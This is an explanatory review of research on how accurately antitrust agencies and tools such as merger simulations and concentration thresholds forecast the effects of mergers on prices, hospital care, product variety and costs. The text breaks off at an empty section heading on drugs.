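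False alarms are rare because the thresholds are high compared with the forecasting error. If the error is 3.5 points, a merger whose predicted price increase only just reaches the threshold would have lowered prices with a probability of about 1% at a threshold of 8.3%, 8% at a threshold of 5%, and 50% at a threshold of zero. So the agencies could become a good deal stricter before they had to worry much about blocking mergers that help customers.

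That result is compatible with Wohlleben and Bernardini's simulations, in which the 2023 concentration thresholds flagged more than half of the mergers that lowered prices. The simulations tested a rule that uses only market shares, whereas the agencies in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model have also investigated the merger. A strict rule for opening investigations can therefore cause many false alarms even if a strict rule for challenging mergers afterwards causes few.

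A rough calculation shows that better forecasting would help little if the threshold stayed at 8.3%. Suppose 100 proposed mergers have an average price effect of 1.8%, roughly what the draft's estimates imply for a market of average concentration, and a standard deviation of 5.97 percentage points. About 62 of them would raise prices, 14 by more than 8.3%. With perfect foresight, an agency would stop those 14 and allow the other 48. With the forecasting error in the draft, it would challenge about 9 mergers and allow about 53 that raise prices. Perfect foresight would therefore reduce the number of misses by only about 5, although it would catch the most damaging mergers. If the agency kept its imperfect forecasts and lowered the threshold to zero, it would miss only about 8, but it would have to challenge 64 mergers, about 11 of which would have lowered prices.

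The agencies can't choose the threshold entirely freely, because they have limited budgets and may decide not to sue if they expect to lose in court. The researchers don't estimate what a challenge costs, so they can't say which threshold would be best. They probably overestimate the extra work that a stricter threshold would create for the agencies, since companies might stop proposing the worst mergers if they knew about the change. They also consider only prices, although in the draft the merging firms cut the number of brands they sold nationally by 4.4% on average.

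### How reliable is the estimate of 3.5 points?

The estimated forecasting error is very uncertain. Only ten mergers in the draft count as challenged. Six led to remedies, and the companies withdrew the other four after the agencies objected. The standard error on the 3.5-point estimate is 1.5 points, so the real figure could be below 1 or above 6. When the researchers used only the merging firms' prices instead of prices across the whole market, the estimated noise in the signal rose from 4.26 points to between 5.5 and 18.4, depending on how they described concentration.

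The threshold fell sharply between the draft and the published version, which is another reason for caution. The drop isn't a complete surprise, because the draft's robustness checks had produced thresholds from 4.0% to 8.0%. Kwoka's average price rise of 7.2% looked close to the draft's threshold, and the researchers thought this might be because economists tend to study borderline mergers. That explanation is now less convincing, because his figure is above the whole published range.

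The model may also count some decisions as bad forecasts when the agency foresaw the price rise but had a weak case or too few staff. If so, the agencies' forecasts are better than the model's results suggest.

The model also can't test whether the agencies' forecasts are calibrated. Suppose one agency forecasts accurately and challenges every merger that it expects to raise prices by more than 6%. Another underestimates every price rise by 4 percentage points and challenges every merger that it expects to raise prices by more than 2%. The two agencies would challenge the same mergers. Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that the agencies' forecasts are right on average, so they would interpret the second agency's underestimates as tolerance for price rises. A reformer would need to know the difference, because the second agency needs better forecasts, while the first needs a lower threshold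 or more money. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to see their forecasts.

### Hospital mergers that standard tools flagged

Researchers can separate a failure to foresee harm from a failure to act on it more directly with hospitals, because they can run the FTC's own forecasting tools on past hospital mergers. Brot, Cooper and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?* for more than 1,000 US hospital mergers between 2002 and 2020. The standard screening tools flagged 20% of them, or more than 200, as likely to reduce competition meaningfully, but the FTC took action against only 13 mergers during the same period. The flagged mergers from 2010 to 2015 raised prices by more than 5%.

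The FTC may not have known about all of these mergers in time, because hospitals had to report only about half of the flagged ones in advance. Even so, the FTC heard about roughly 100 of them, several times the number it acted against.

In an announcement from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Zarek Brot-Goldberg, one of the researchers, suggests that the main reason for the FTC's inaction is a lack of money. The FTC spent an average of $136 million a year on antitrust enforcement between 2010 and 2015. The hospital mergers in an average year, about 53, raised spending on privately insured patients by $204 million in the following year alone (Medical Xpress, 2024). The comparison suggests that a larger budget would be good value, but it doesn't prove that a small budget caused the inaction. A flag from a screening tool is also much weaker evidence than a court would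 want.

The FTC's record in court fits the idea that it held back from challenging some mergers. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) reports that the FTC has challenged 15 mergers of general hospitals since 2008 and prevented 12. State law protected two of the other three, so the FTC lost only one case on the merits. An agency that wins nearly every case probably leaves unchallenged some mergers it would have a reasonable chance of stopping.

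### What happened after the FTC took a closer look

Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum studied 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016. Brand and Rosenbaum work at the FTC, so the team could use its internal records to see how closely the staff had examined each merger. Prices rose by about 5% on average, but the full increase took four or five years to appear, so a study that stopped after two years would have missed much of it. The delay is probably because hospitals and insurers only renegotiate their contracts every few years.

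Among the mergers that hospitals had reported in advance, prices rose by about 8% when the agencies had issued a second request. There was no statistically significant increase when staff had taken the full 30 days without asking for more information, but prices rose by about 9% when the agencies had cleared the merger before the 30 days were up. Judging by the first two groups, the agencies seem to have been good at picking out the riskier mergers, but the increase after early clearance is evidence against that.

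The early clearances look like failures of foresight, and Brand and colleagues found a possible explanation. The FTC measures competition between hospitals mainly by estimating how many of one hospital's patients would switch to the other. Among mergers in which few patients would have switched, the agencies cleared 59% early if the merged hospital system was large and 39% if it was small. Yet when two large systems merged, prices rose by 4% to 13%, even at hospitals more than 50 miles from the nearest hospital on the other side of the deal. An insurer that sells to employers across a whole state may need hospitals in both places. A merger can then weaken the insurer's bargaining position even if no patient would ever choose between those hospitals, and a tool based only on patients' choices would miss this effect.

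The 8% rise after second requests is harder to interpret. The staff were suspicious enough to investigate, but the mergers went ahead, in some cases perhaps with a remedy. The agencies may have lacked the money or staff to challenge them, which would be a failure to act. They may have decided that the mergers were harmless, in which case their forecast was wrong. Or they may have expected better care to make up for higher prices, and prices alone can't show whether they were right. Brand and colleagues can't tell which explanation is correct. The agencies issued second requests for only about 2% of the completed mergers in the data, roughly a dozen, so a few unusual cases could have had a large effect on the average.

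There is a similar pattern in Europe. *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl, 2026) studied 202 mergers that the European Commission had reviewed. It used revenue to judge their effects because price data were not available for so many industries. Firms normally set prices high enough that raising them further would reduce revenue, because they would lose more from departing customers than they would gain from the rest. If the merged firm's revenue is lower than what the two firms would have earned separately, it has probably used its market power to raise prices. If revenue is higher, the merger has probably cut costs or improved the products.

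By this measure, the average merger neither helped nor hurt customers, but about 20% of the approved mergers did significant harm. Of the 15 that the Commission had investigated in depth, six (40%) did significant harm. If those 15 had been no riskier than the rest, six or more would have been harmful only about 6% of the time. The Commission, like its American counterparts, therefore seems to have had some success in choosing which mergers to investigate, but also seems to have allowed harmful ones after investigating them. However, the method relies on a particular theory of how firms compete, and revenue measures harm less directly than price does.

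### Did tougher enforcement reduce the harm?

If the agencies can identify many harmful mergers in advance, stricter enforcement should reduce price rises even without better forecasts. There is some evidence of this in hospital mergers. Brand and colleagues found that three years after merging, hospitals that merged in 2009 had prices about 9% higher, compared with only about 1% higher for those that merged in 2013. The FTC had resumed challenging hospital mergers in 2008, and its new cases may have discouraged hospitals from proposing the most harmful ones.

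The mix of mergers changed in ways that make the decline harder to explain. The share of merging hospitals that competed closely for patients rose from 7% in 2009–2011 to 18% in 2012–2014, which should have made the price increases larger. But the share of hospitals moving from a small system to a large one rose from 6% to 17%, and there is some evidence that these mergers lower prices. Hospitals may have turned to more efficient mergers because they expected the FTC to challenge the others, or for reasons unrelated to antitrust.

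The timing only partly supports the idea that court victories deterred hospitals. The FTC won an important case in Rockford, Illinois, in 2012, but three other major victories came in 2014 and 2016, too late to affect mergers that closed in 2013. Brand and colleagues describe the evidence as only suggestive. If hospitals did drop their worst merger plans, even a complete list of completed mergers would miss part of the benefit of stricter enforcement.

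## Forecasting tools tested against actual price changes

The agencies' forecasting tools are easier to test than their unpublished forecasts. Most of the tools need only data from before a merger, so economists can run them on old deals and compare the results with later price changes. They have focused mostly on merger simulation because, unlike concentration thresholds and upward pricing pressure, it produces a price forecast.

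### How a merger simulation produces a price

Suppose brands A and B each sell 100 units a week at $10. From past sales, an analyst estimates that a $1 price increase costs a brand 25 of those sales, and that a quarter of the lost buyers switch to the other brand. The simplest demand curve that fits these facts is a straight line:

Sales of A = 287.5 − 25 × P_A + 6.25 × P_B

P_A and P_B are the two prices, and the equation for B is the same with the prices swapped.

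The analyst then infers what a unit costs to make. If A's owner raised the price by one cent, it would earn an extra cent on each of its 100 sales, or $1, and lose a quarter of a sale. If $10 is already the most profitable price, the gain and the loss must cancel out, so a quarter of a sale is worth $1 in profit and a whole sale is worth $4. The unit cost must therefore be $6. The analyst derives this figure entirely from the demand estimate and the assumption of Bertrand competition, without looking at any accounts.

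Now suppose one company buys both brands. An extra cent on A still brings in $1, but a quarter of the profit lost on A comes back through B, so the increase costs only 75 cents. The owner raises both prices until gains and losses balance again at $10.67, a predicted rise of 6.7%. If the merger also cut unit costs by 5%, the predicted rise would be 5.2%. Costs would have to fall by about 22% to keep the price at $10. A real simulation repeats this calculation for every brand in the market, often separately for each region.

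On a straight demand curve, each $1 price increase loses 25 sales, which is a growing percentage as sales shrink. An analyst could instead assume constant elasticity, which here means that each 1% price increase loses about 2.5% of sales at any price. Both curves fit everything the analyst knows about the market before the merger, but they give very different forecasts.

| Lost buyers who switch to the other brand | Predicted rise, straight-line demand | Predicted rise, constant elasticity |
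|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 28.6% |

If every market had the same type of demand curve, an analyst who assumed the wrong type would still rank these two mergers correctly, although the forecasts would be wrong by a factor of about four. When markets have different curves, the ranking can be wrong too. The merger with 10% switching raises prices by 8.0% in a constant-elasticity market, while the merger with 25% switching raises them by 6.7% in a straight-line market. An analyst who used one curve for both would wrongly predict a larger price rise from the second merger.

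Upward pricing pressure can be calculated without choosing a demand curve because it doesn't predict a price. With 25% switching, the pressure on each price is $1 whichever curve is right. An analyst can turn this into a rough forecast by multiplying it by the pass-through rate, the amount a firm adds to its price when its unit cost rises by a dollar. With constant elasticity that amount is about $1.67, so the forecast is a price rise of about $1.67. This is well below the correct $2.86 but much closer than the 67 cents from a full simulation with the wrong curve. The shortcut is only this accurate if the analyst has good evidence on pass-through.

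Several other assumptions can fail. The merger may change costs by more or less than the analyst expects. The remaining firms may find it easier to avoid competing hard. The standard method leaves this out because it assumes firms compete in the same way before and after the merger (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*). Companies may also redesign or drop products. Mazzeo, Seim and Varela (2012) allowed simulated firms to do this and found it could change a merger's effects substantially, particularly when the merging firms had sold similar products.

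### Airlines, motor oil and syrup

The economist Craig Peters published one of the first tests in 2006, using five US airline mergers from the 1980s. Fares rose 7% to 30% after these mergers. *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2008) reports that Peters's simulations were wrong by an average of 11 percentage points with one model of demand and 9 points with another. The simulations predicted the largest rise for Northwest and Republic, which had the smallest actual rise, and one of the smallest for Continental and People Express, which had the largest.

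Peters attributed much of the gap to changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed. The simulations predicted a significant fare rise for every merger, and fares rose after every one. But since the sample contained no harmless merger, an agency could have done equally well by predicting a rise every time.

Weinberg and Hosken simulated two mergers that Ashenfelter and Hosken had already studied, one of them harmless. Pennzoil bought the rival motor oil Quaker State, and Aurora Foods, which owned Mrs. Butterworth's syrup, bought Log Cabin. Both deals looked ideal for simulation because the products were long established, few brands competed, and no important new brand had arrived recently. Weinberg and Hosken used three models of demand. The most flexible, the "almost ideal demand system", estimates from the data how buyers switch between each pair of brands. Linear demand uses straight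 lines, as in the example above. Logit demand assumes that buyers who leave one brand spread across the others in proportion to market share.

The table compares the forecasts with the actual price changes, which Weinberg and Hosken measured against store brands.

| Brand | Actual change | Almost ideal | Linear | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennzoil | +3.7% | +2.6% | +0.4% | +0.05% |
| Quaker State | +7.7% | +7.5% | +4.1% | +0.2% |
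| Log Cabin | +1.4% | +23.5% | +2.7% | +5.9% |
| Mrs. Butterworth's | −2.1% | +21.6% | +4.4% | +7.6% |

The actual price changes for the two syrups were too small to distinguish from chance, yet all three models predicted larger rises for syrup, on average, than for motor oil. If an agency had blocked any merger with a predicted rise above 5%, most of the simulations would have led it to wrongly block the syrup merger and wrongly allow the oil merger. The oil forecasts did correctly show Quaker State's price rising more than Pennzoil's, and those from the most flexible model were close to the actual figures.

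Weinberg and Hosken looked for the cause of the errors. They repeated the simulations with demand estimated from sales after the mergers, in case buyers' habits had changed, but the forecasts for syrup were still generally larger than the actual price changes. They also calculated what cost changes would explain the gap. With logit demand, the cost of making Mrs. Butterworth's would have had to fall by about 18%. That is hard to believe, because the product is mostly corn syrup and artificial flavouring, and Aurora had no obvious way to make it so much more cheaply.

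The predictions depended heavily on assumptions about buyers who leave the market. Someone who stops buying Log Cabin may switch to another syrup or give up syrup. To allow for this in the logit model, the analyst has to guess how much syrup people might conceivably buy. The predicted price rise for Log Cabin is 5.8% if the guess is one serving per person per month, but only 0.2% if it is one serving per person per day. Sales data can't settle which guess is right. In the flexible model, the predicted rise for Log Cabin fell from 23.5% to 6.5% when Weinberg and Hosken assumed that a 1% rise in all syrup prices would cut total syrup purchases by 2% instead of 1%. A US Department of Agriculture estimate put the cut at 1.3%, which would give a predicted rise of about 17%, still far too high.

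A standard improvement in method made the forecasts worse. Shops may charge more when a brand is popular, which can hide how many buyers a higher price drives away. Economists often use the brand's prices in other regions to isolate price changes that come from costs. When Weinberg and Hosken applied this method to the flexible model, it predicted a 216% rise for Pennzoil and a 235% fall for Mrs. Butterworth's, although no price can fall by more than 100%. An agency would reject such forecasts. The less extreme forecasts are a bigger worry, because Weinberg and Hosken found nothing in the underlying demand estimates that would have let an analyst spot the problem before the merger.

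Actual price changes may not isolate the merger's effect. Castrol and Mobil, which took no part in the oil merger, became 8% and 7% more expensive relative to store brands, while the flexible model predicted rises of about 1% or less. These rivals may have raised prices because of the merger, in which case the simulations missed an important part of the harm. Or something unrelated may have pushed up the price of branded oil generally. In that case, the merger may have raised prices less than the table suggests, and the low forecasts for Pennzoil and Quaker State would be more accurate than they appear.

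### Cases where the forecasts came closer

Some simulations have done much better. The Swedish painkiller merger allowed an unusually direct test because someone had simulated it during the official investigation. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven compared that simulation with prices over the following two years. It had predicted a 34% rise in the merging firms' prices, which actually rose by 42%, or by 35% relative to a comparison group.

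This forecast deserves more weight than most of the others because no one could have adjusted the model to fit the outcome. However, the risk from this merger was easy to see. The simulation divided painkillers into segments between which buyers seldom switched, and the merging firms were the only competitors in the largest segment. Anyone looking at market shares would also have had reason to worry, but could not have predicted from them that prices would rise by about a third.

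Weinberg and Hosken describe another success, a 2000 study by the economist Aviv Nevo in which simulated price changes were close to the actual ones after two mergers of breakfast cereal makers. They also mention a test that didn't involve a merger. When a large US tax increase raised the cost of selling beer, assuming that brewers set prices independently predicted the new prices well, while assuming that they colluded did not. The pricing part of a simulation can therefore work. But a tax, unlike a merger, doesn't change who owns the brands or give managers a new opportunity to reorganise factories or rethink their relations with competitors.

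Choosing a model that suits the industry can improve forecasts. Petrol from one refinery is much like petrol from another, so an analyst might assume that refiners decide how much to produce and let the market set the price (Cournot competition). Williams, in *Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger*, tested this on Tesoro's 2013 purchase of BP's Los Angeles refinery, which had little if any effect on petrol prices in the city. That result was inconsistent with the standard Cournot model's forecast but consistent with the forecast of a model in which some smaller suppliers accept the market price. The second model also implied more believable profit margins. Consistency is a fairly weak test, however, because an imprecise estimate of the actual effect is consistent with many forecasts.

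Chiang and colleagues tried to infer from data how firms compete, instead of assuming it. They trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model, on past airfares to estimate how prices depend on costs, market shares and buyers' readiness to switch. They applied it to the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, which raised fares by 2.9% according to a difference-in-differences estimate. The standard simulation predicted a median rise of 1.5%, and the new method predicted 2.1%.

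The medians understate the difference between the two methods. Chiang and colleagues also averaged the squared errors in the predicted fares, which gives extra weight to very bad forecasts. The new method cut this measure by more than 80%, equivalent to reducing the typical error by a little more than half. But it needs a long record of markets with different numbers and combinations of competitors, which airlines provide because they compete on thousands of routes. If a merger would create a market unlike any in the data, the network has little to learn from, and Chiang and colleagues accept that a model based on economic theory may then be the better choice.

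### Newer screens for hospital mergers

Christopher Garmon, who later co-wrote the study of 558 hospital mergers, applied older and newer screening methods to 28 hospital mergers and compared the results with the price changes that followed. His study is one of the few to test several tools on more than a handful of mergers. The newer screens, which estimate how many patients would switch between the merging hospitals, were better than the older methods based on market share at identifying the mergers that raised prices.

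The improvement probably affected enforcement as well as research. Balan and Brand (2015), in *Simulating Hospital Merger Simulations*, count 12 FTC enforcement actions since 2008 against mergers of hospitals, physician groups and similar providers, compared with one in the previous eight years. They link the increase closely to new methods of analysis, including simulations designed for hospitals.

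### The test on 101 mergers

All of these tests are small. The three economists who wrote the study of American consumer goods later ran a much larger test with two others. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) simulated 101 completed mergers of consumer goods makers and compared the predicted price changes with the actual ones. It also tested the structural presumption and quick approximations of a merger's effect.

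The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than the mergers produced, so they were badly calibrated. But they identified the mergers with large price changes better than either the structural presumption or the approximations. This is the best evidence so far that a full simulation is worth the extra work, because the sample is about 50 times as large as Weinberg and Hosken's and includes many harmless mergers.

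Concentration explains only a small part of the variation in price effects, so a forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to do better than a concentration threshold. An earlier version of the study, covering 92 mergers, was listed in the January 2026 programme for the Industrial Organization Society's *Testing Conduct* (2026) conference session. Its summary described the predictions as correlated with the actual price changes but of "limited predictive power". Using a simulation to decide which of two mergers to investigate will therefore work better than comparing market shares, but will still often lead to the wrong choice. Agencies also have documents and testimony, so their overall forecasting error, which may be about 3.5 percentage points, could well be smaller than that of a simulation alone.

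A tool with good ranking and poor calibration is still useful, because past errors can help correct its predictions. Suppose a simulation predicts price rises of 4%, 8% and 12% for three mergers, and the actual rises are 1%, 3% and 5%. Halving each prediction and subtracting 1 point gives the actual rise for all three. If the actual rises were instead 5%, 1% and 3%, no adjustment that kept the predictions in the same order could match them.

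A correction for forecast errors has to come from similar mergers. Peters's airline simulations mostly predicted price increases that were too small, while simulations of consumer goods mergers typically predicted price changes that were too large. An agency that learned to halve its forecasts for soup and shampoo would make its airline forecasts worse if it halved those too. Halving would also have been a mistake for some consumer goods, such as motor oil.

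### Did the agencies' own choices create the overprediction?

The 101 mergers all went ahead, which could make an accurate simulation seem to overpredict price rises. For example, a simulation might predict an 8% price rise for each of ten proposed mergers. Five would raise prices by 12% and five by 4%, so the simulation is right on average. The agency also reads company documents and talks to customers, which helps it identify and block four of the five worst mergers. The remaining six raise prices by an average of 5.3%. A researcher who can only study those six will conclude that the simulation overpredicts by almost 3 percentage points.

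This must happen to some extent, but blocked mergers are probably too few to explain much of the gap. In the 2023 draft of the earlier study of consumer goods, the agencies had challenged only 10 of 130 mergers, or one for every 12 they allowed. If the simulations were right on average for all proposed mergers and overpredicted by 2 points for the allowed ones, the challenged mergers would have had to raise prices by about 24 points more than predicted. An agency seems unlikely to find mergers that extreme, especially since some harmful ones got through.

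Companies are more likely to propose a merger if they expect it to cut their costs, and a simulation that leaves out those savings will predict too large a price rise. The January version of the study found signs of such savings, and signs that firms did not compete after merging the way the standard model assumes. But the researchers inferred both effects from the gap between predicted and actual prices. A badly chosen demand curve can produce the same gap, so some of what they count as savings could be the result of that choice.

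An agency would need to know which explanation is right before it adjusted its forecasts. If the overprediction comes from cost savings, the next proposed merger is likely to have similar savings, and the agency should lower its forecast. If it comes from the agency having blocked bad mergers, the forecasts for newly proposed mergers were right, and lowering them would let more harmful mergers through.

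The simulation method may also matter. Andrews and Ormosi (2026), in *Not All Simulations Are Alike*, reviewed 22 simulation models in 16 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2018. Some analysts estimated demand from detailed sales data. Others calibrated it by choosing numbers that reproduce a few known facts, such as market shares and profit margins. The estimated models generally predicted smaller price rises. The merging firms' own models did not systematically predict smaller rises than the Commission's. If simulations usually overstate price rises, the estimated models may be more accurate, but Andrews and Ormosi compared forecasts only with each other, not with later prices.

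They also found that when both sides estimated demand statistically, their forecasts tended to converge, which they argue is a promising basis for restoring confidence in simulations. In an earlier version, *Merger simulations in EU merger control*, Andrews and Ormosi (2025) report that the use of simulations in EU cases has declined since the late 2010s, which suggests that confidence does need restoring. But agreement between two models is reassuring only if they make different assumptions. For example, Weinberg and Hosken's three models all predicted a rise in syrup prices, but they all assumed Bertrand competition.

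### Tests on invented markets

Economists can't observe what would have happened after a merger that an agency blocked, and even for completed mergers they can only estimate the price effect. Some avoid both problems by simulating markets. They specify how buyers and firms behave, calculate the price before and after a merger, and check which tools would have predicted the change. Every simulated merger goes ahead, so they can count false alarms as easily as misses.

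Wohlleben and Bernardini ran a test of this kind on the 2010 and 2023 American concentration thresholds. The 2023 thresholds missed almost none of the harmful mergers but flagged more than half of those that lowered prices. They report that switching from the 2010 thresholds doubled the share of all simulated mergers flagged, from 38.5% to 77.7%. The additional mergers raised prices by only 1% to 2% on average. On these figures, most of the mergers that the 2023 change added to the agencies' workload would do little harm.

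The very low miss rates are harder to believe because the simulated buyers follow the logit model and switch in proportion to market share. If two firms have shares of 15% and 10%, about 12% of the buyers who leave the larger firm for a competitor will choose the smaller one. The merger adds 300 to the HHI, which is calculated from the same two shares. In a real market, firms of that size might be each other's closest rivals, with 40% of the buyers who leave one choosing the other, or they might barely compete, and the HHI would still rise by 300. The test leaves out such cases, which are the main reason a concentration threshold might miss a harmful merger.

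A merger simulation would do even better in these markets. With the same demand model and the right data, it would predict every price change exactly, because the same calculation generated those changes. Whenever the tool and the invented market share an assumption, the test can show how well the tool works if that assumption is true, but an agency also needs to know how often it is true.

The invented mergers also have small benefits. Wohlleben and Bernardini assumed that each would cut the merged firm's costs by between 0% and 5%, which leaves little room for large price falls. Real mergers vary more, and price falls of more than 3% seem to have been common among the consumer goods mergers. The false alarm rates therefore apply to mergers that would lower prices slightly. A rule that is tolerable for those could do much more harm if it blocked mergers with large savings.

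Wohlleben and Bernardini repeated the test with four other combinations of demand and competition models, including Cournot. The price effects changed but their broad conclusions did not, so the result of comparing the 2010 and 2023 thresholds is less likely to be due to the logit model. These checks don't make the individual error rates reliable for real mergers, because every version pairs firms at random, whereas real companies choose their partners.

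*Do Local Merger Screens Work?* (2026), by the consulting firm BRG, tests a different threshold, which authorities use when a merger involves many local shops. In its simulation, shoppers live on a square grid and choose between nearby shops based on price and distance. The rule flags an area if the merged firm would have more than 40% of sales there and the merger adds more than 5 percentage points to its share. An area counted as risky if the merger raised the price at its central shop by more than 5%. The rule caught most of the risky areas, but it also flagged almost half of the safe ones, even with perfectly accurate market shares.

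The reason is much the same as in the two demand curves example. When BRG held shoppers' habits and the number of shops constant, a larger increase in market share reliably came with a larger price rise. When it changed how much shoppers disliked travelling or paying more, the same increase in share could come with a very different price rise. Market shares can therefore be a fairly good way to rank the local areas affected by one supermarket merger, but a poor way to compare that merger with one between petrol stations.

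Researchers can make such tests harder by creating markets in which the tool's assumptions are false. Chiang and colleagues did this by varying the kind of competition. Their neural network did nearly as well as a simulation that assumed the correct kind, and much better than simulations that assumed the wrong one. A tool that passes a harder test can still fail on real mergers. Weinberg and Hosken cite a study by Bass, Huang and Rojas in which logit demand gave the best forecasts across a range of invented markets, including some where buyers did not behave as the logit model assumes. When Weinberg and Hosken applied logit demand to a motor oil merger, it predicted price rises of 0.2% or less for two brands whose prices rose by about 4% and 8%.

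## Effects on quality, choice and costs

After a merger, a hospital's care can get worse while its prices stay the same, and a merged firm can drop a brand that shoppers wanted without raising prices. Reviewers therefore have to forecast effects on quality and choice as well as on prices. They also have to judge the benefits that merging firms promise, such as better care or lower production costs. Economists have checked these forecasts far less often than price forecasts.

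### Care after hospital mergers

Hospitals often promise that mergers will improve care and cut costs, as Mukherjee (2020) reports in *Hospitals Say Mergers Help Patients and Save Money*. This is plausible, because a well-run hospital system might manage a struggling hospital better, and surgeons might get better at an operation by doing it more often. But a hospital with fewer competitors has less reason to please its patients.

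Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied 246 US hospitals that other hospitals or hospital systems bought between 2009 and 2013. They compared changes in care at these hospitals with changes at 1,986 hospitals that kept the same owner. The comparison group excluded hospitals within five miles of an acquired one, because the merger might have affected them too. The four measures of quality were a combined score from patient surveys, a combined score for how often hospitals provided particular treatments and services, and the death and readmission rates of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

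| Measure | Change by the third year, relative to other hospitals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patient experience | −0.17 standard deviations | −0.26 to −0.07 |
| Treatments and services | +0.22 standard deviations | +0.05 to +0.38 |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | −0.03 percentage points | −0.20 to +0.14 |
| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | −0.10 percentage points | −0.53 to +0.34 |

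The fall in patient experience scores would move a hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Scores kept falling for four years, so temporary disruption from combining the hospitals is an unlikely cause. Treatments improved, but almost entirely before the mergers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new owners.

The study found no significant change in deaths, but the estimate is imprecise. At a hospital with 3,000 Medicare admissions a year, about the average for the acquired hospitals, the confidence interval runs from six fewer deaths a year to four more. The study therefore rules out a large average improvement in survival, but not a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

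Some mergers may well have saved lives. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. Rural hospitals may have more to gain from a richer owner, and they made up only about a fifth of the acquired hospitals in Beaulieu and colleagues' study. But Jiang and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital, so a merged hospital that sent more of its sickest patients elsewhere would have seemed to improve.

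Among the hospital mergers it investigated closely, the FTC may have allowed some because it expected better care to make up for higher prices. These average results give that expectation little support, although the investigated mergers may have been unusual.

A reviewer might have predicted some of the decline, because patient experience fell mainly at hospitals whose buyers already had poor scores, and those scores were public before the merger. Hospitals bought by high-scoring buyers showed no corresponding improvement. Beaulieu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. They did not measure how closely the merging hospitals had competed, so their study can't show whether the FTC's estimates of patient switching also identify the mergers that make care worse.

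Some states try to make the promises easier to check. According to *Considerations for state-imposed conditions on healthcare provider transactions*, nearly all of Maine's conditional approvals have required three years of annual quality reports. But reports from the merged hospital alone can't show what would have happened without the merger.

### Brands and shops

In the December 2023 draft of the consumer goods study, merging firms cut their national brands by 4.4% on average, but a minority of mergers accounted for most of the decline. The median cut was only 0.3%, while in a quarter of mergers the firms cut their brands by more than 10%. Rivals also cut theirs, by 2.7% on average, so part of the decline may have had a cause that affected the whole market, such as supermarkets deciding to stock fewer brands.

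Many merged firms also widened their distribution. In 37% of the draft's mergers, the merged firm sold its products in more stores than the two firms combined had before the merger, and in 42% it took brands into new metropolitan areas. But in the quarter of mergers with the worst store losses, the merged firm stopped supplying 38% of the stores that only the acquired company had supplied, compared with 12% of those that both companies had supplied. Shoppers at the dropped stores lost products that a national price index would still include.

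In the same draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the merging firms sold 7.1% less on average, even though their average prices did not change. Price changes at individual firms explained very little of the variation in sales (the correlation was −0.11). Sales tended to fall more where firms had cut more brands, so at least some of the missing brands probably mattered to buyers. If those brands had only duplicated others that the firm still sold, most buyers should have switched to those and total sales should hardly have fallen. Some of the drop may not be real. The largest falls disappeared when the researchers looked only at food, possibly because makers of other goods had moved their sales to kinds of shops that the data cover poorly.

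*Product Repositioning by Merging Firms* (Atalay, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) examined which products disappear after a merger. Across 66 mergers of consumer goods makers, it also found a net reduction in the number of products. The firms mostly added and dropped products at the edges of their combined range, and their products became more alike. A merged company with nine sauces and one brand of crackers would be more likely to drop the crackers than a sauce that closely resembles another. This fits the idea that companies save money by concentrating on what they know how to make. A reviewer who looks only at the products on which the two firms compete most closely may therefore miss the products most likely to be dropped.

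Mergers can also increase variety. In an article for PYMNTS, Atalay and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more variety after radio broadcasters merged. An owner of two rock stations in one city has a reason to switch one to jazz so that they stop taking each other's listeners. An owner of two similar snacks might also make one more distinct, or might drop one to save money. Economic theory doesn't predict whether a merger will raise or lower variety, whereas a reviewer can start by expecting a merger of rivals to raise prices unless costs fall.

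### Cost savings

A reviewer who accepts a company's estimate of its cost savings is also relying on a forecast. Few economists have checked whether such savings appear. In slides from 2022, Demirer and Karaduman attribute this to the data, which usually include a firm's revenue but not its physical output. Suppose a factory spends $600 making 100 units and sells them for $10 each. After a merger it raises the price to $10.50 and sells 98 units, which cost $588 to make. Its revenue per dollar of cost rises from $1.67 to $1.75, so it looks 5% more productive, even though each unit still costs $6 to make.

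Studies of electricity avoid this problem because researchers can measure a power plant's output directly. Demirer and Karaduman (2024), in *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?*, studied thousands of ownership changes at US power plants using hourly records. Acquired plants became 2% more efficient on average, starting five months after the acquisition. About three-quarters of the gain came from running the plants better, and the rest from changes in how firms allocated production. The plants also produced more and had fewer outages.

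Efficiency rose 5% when a plant got a new direct owner, but did not change significantly when only the parent company changed. Typically, an efficient firm had bought a plant from a less efficient one and raised it to its own standard. Before believing a promise of savings, reviewers can therefore check whether the buyer will run the business itself and whether it already runs similar businesses better than the seller does.

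Savings of this size would do little to offset the loss of competition between close rivals. In the earlier simulation of two brands, a 2% saving would reduce the predicted price rise only from 6.7% to 6.1%. But if the merging firms barely compete, small savings could be enough to lower prices.

Power plants may also be a favourable case. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints the abstract of a study by the economists Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce, who looked at a wide range of industries. They found that mergers raised markups, the gap between price and cost, but found little evidence that factories became more productive or that companies saved money by moving production to better factories or cutting administration. A gain of 2% could be hard to detect with less precise data, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. But together they give a reviewer little reason to assume large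 savings without specific evidence, which is hard to get because outsiders can't easily verify what companies promise.

### Drugs that never reach the market

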